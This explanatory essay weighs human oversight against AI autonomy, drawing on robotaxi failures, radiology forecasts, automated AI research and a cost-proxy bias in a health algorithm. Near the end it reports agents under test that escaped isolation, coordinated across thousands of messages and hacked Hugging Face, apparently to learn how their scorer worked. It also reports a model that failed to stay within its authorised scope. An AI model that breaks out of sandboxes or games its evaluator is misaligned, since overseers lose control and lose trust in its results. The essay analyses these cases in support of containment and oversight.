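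Remote assistants can give wrong advice. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Texas stopped for a school bus. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), other vehicles then passed the bus, and the car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary. If they hold up, the car was right to stop, and the assistant's wrong answer led it to break the law. Every company in the Markey investigation had claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice.

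### One fault in every car

Waymo's software had also contributed to this mistake before. The Star reports that the company acknowledged a software issue in December, after its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven on. The Austin school district said five incidents occurred in November after a software update meant to solve the problem. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas one human driver passing a school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so.

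This kind of risk doesn't show up in average failure rates. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a bad mistake each day. About one of them makes a mistake per day, and ten almost never do so on the same day. Now suppose 1,000 cars share a fault that some unusual event triggers on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day. The company also has nearly an even chance of running the cars for two years without seeing the fault, so a good record over that period is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist.

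During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They sent so many questions at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff treat each car separately.

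Remote help is cheap because cars usually need it at different times. But suppose 1,000 cars each need help every five minutes, which makes 200 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 60 cars a minute. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Hiring more assistants wouldn't help if the disaster also cut the phone network. The cars would have to move out of the road by themselves, so the remedy in this case is probably to make them more autonomous.

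### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added it might take ten.

The ten years have almost passed, and radiologists are in short supply. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by about 48% since 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

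His prediction about images was partly right. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a program outperformed 78% of the radiologists at interpreting chest X-rays. But such results did not mean that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists. Many of the programs detect only particular conditions, and they can do worse on scans from hospitals whose data they weren't trained on. Approval and payment rules are also generally based on a doctor reading the scan.

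Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up only 36% of their time. If a program took over half the reading, it would save 18% of their hours. If demand for radiologists' work also grew by 22%, hospitals would need as many of them as before. Such growth is quite possible when scans become quicker and cheaper.

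Acting on the forecast could have done serious harm. Radiologists in the United States train for at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2016, hospitals would have had almost no new radiologists from about 2021. Training too many radiologists would have been a much smaller problem, because doctors can move to other work.

Radiologists could still lose jobs to automation in the long run. Programs that read whole scans and write the report would take over more of the job than programs that look for one condition. If demand for scans stopped growing, even single-condition programs could reduce the number of radiologists hospitals need.

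### Machines that do AI research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the research can be done without people. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

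OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks. If, for example, agents succeeded at 60% of tasks and needed help with 55% of those, they would complete 27% of all tasks alone.

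Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell the systems they describe. Anthropic's figures also shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line, because companies presumably start by automating the research that is easiest to specify and check, so the remaining 74% may be harder than the first 26%.

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes research as easier to automate when tasks are narrow and results are quick and scored automatically. In AutoResearch, for example, an agent edits a single file, runs an experiment of at most five minutes and gets an automatic score. Academic research seldom offers such narrow tasks or quick results, and the value of a discovery may take years to become clear.

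Abdelmoneum and colleagues use a system of 23 specialised agents to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. They want the researcher to intervene no more than ten times, whereas such a paper now often takes them about 1,000 prompts. People remain responsible for checking that the paper is new and correct, and for deciding whether to publish it. The team says it isn't trying to automate the whole path from idea to article, but adds "Yet" in a footnote to that statement.

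### Wrong goals and exceeded authority

A system can be accurate at the wrong task. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and others studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its builders had trained it to predict future medical costs, as a stand-in for patients' need for care. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

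A doctor approving each referral might also have missed the problem, since the researchers found it by comparing large groups of patients. Full automation makes such studies more urgent, because a system given the wrong goal will keep optimizing for it until someone examines the results.

Agents add another risk because they choose their own steps and may do things that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

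This is strong evidence against giving such agents broad autonomy now. More capable agents would not necessarily be safer, because a capable agent does more damage when it exceeds its authority. The incident also combines all three objections. The agents seem to have pursued information about their score, they went beyond what their developers had authorised, and hundreds of them did it together.

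But a person would have struggled to supervise the agents step by step. Spending ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages and files would take about 194 hours. It would have been more useful to have barriers the agents couldn't get past, alarms, and a quick way to shut everything down.

People can also refuse to release a system. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's decision applied to the whole system, so people didn't have to catch its errors one by one. The company had an obvious commercial reason to release the model, so the decision is also a counterexample to the competition argument, at least for now. If a rival releases a similar model first, OpenAI may find it harder to wait.

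### Work that nobody can check

Human oversight works only if the overseer can tell good work from bad. As systems become more capable, they will produce work that their overseers can't judge. If a mathematician can follow only half of a 200-page proof by an AI system, her approval is weak evidence that the other half is correct, and keeping her in the loop may not be a real safeguard.

The evidence that a system is good enough to run without a human in the loop may depend on that same human's judgment, which weakens the case for removing her. For example, if she helps write the answers used to score the system, a program that copies her mistakes can outscore one that is always right.

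An experiment with AI models suggests that a strong student can outperform a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained one version of GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and another on correct answers. On language tasks, the first version typically closed about half the performance gap between the weaker model and the second version. It closed much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers, which the overseer of a superhuman system would lack.

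Checking is sometimes much easier than doing the work. A program can verify a formal proof that no person could have found, and a passenger doesn't need to understand a car's software to know whether the car crashed. King argues that science has an advantage here because nature doesn't try to deceive anyone, so an experiment can show that a hypothesis is wrong no matter who proposed it. But someone still has to choose an experiment that tests the right thing, and an agent that reports its own results could misreport them.

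Other AI systems can do some of the checking, as long as they don't share the first system's errors. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that when the theory agents and experiment agents shared too much information, they picked up each other's blind spots. The researchers now keep the two groups mostly separate and let them exchange information at set points.

Where none of these methods works, people debating whether to keep the overseer can't assume either that she is catching errors or that there are none. The organisation can still limit the damage a mistake could do, and extend the system's authority only as outcomes become known.

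### Bounded tasks and open-ended work

The evidence for autonomy comes mostly from bounded tasks, where the possible actions are limited and someone can check the results fairly soon. Driving on mapped city streets is bounded, even though traffic is often unpredictable. Running a research programme is open-ended, because the researcher has to decide what to work on, which tools to use and what would count as success.

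The accuracy argument applies to open-ended work only where someone can count the errors. A taxi company can compare crashes per million miles, but a laboratory has no comparable rate for badly chosen research questions. It would have to wait years to find out whether an AI system chose better questions than its scientists, and by then it would probably be using a different system.

Long projects also require much greater reliability at each step. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, which found that AI systems' results on tasks of different lengths fit a pattern of exponential decay. In the simplest version, a system is equally likely to fail at every moment. If it completes half of all tasks that take *T* hours, its chance of completing one that takes *t* hours is

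*p* = 0.5<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

With *T* at 16 hours, the system would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. The data come mainly from software and research engineering. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better, but a system that has finished a two-day project can still be far from reliable enough to run one unsupervised.

The speed argument mostly doesn't apply to research. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, but a laboratory can usually wait a day for a person to decide whether to start a new line of research. If it can't wait because a rival is moving faster, the case for autonomy rests on the competition argument.

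The advantage of scale partly applies to AI scientists. They could explore far more hypotheses than people can, including many that would otherwise go untested, but someone or something then has to sort the correct results from the false ones. If 10,000 agents each produce one finding a week and 5% are wrong, the field gains 500 false findings a week, and other agents may build on them before anyone notices.

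Competitive pressure to remove people applies fully to open-ended work, because a company can gain from removing them whether or not anyone can check the results. Relying on market pressure is therefore riskier there than in work that is easy to check. If a taxi company removes its drivers too early, the public will see the crashes, but a laboratory that removes its scientists too early may publish plausible mistakes for years.

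Organisations can decide separately how much autonomy to allow in each part of an open-ended job. A laboratory could let an agent run any number of five-minute experiments on a sealed computer, while people choose the research question, decide what to publish and control access to everything outside the computer. As better tests become available, the laboratory could let the agent do more alone. The seal has to hold even if the agent looks for a way through it. In July, the isolation around OpenAI's agents failed to hold when they looked for one.
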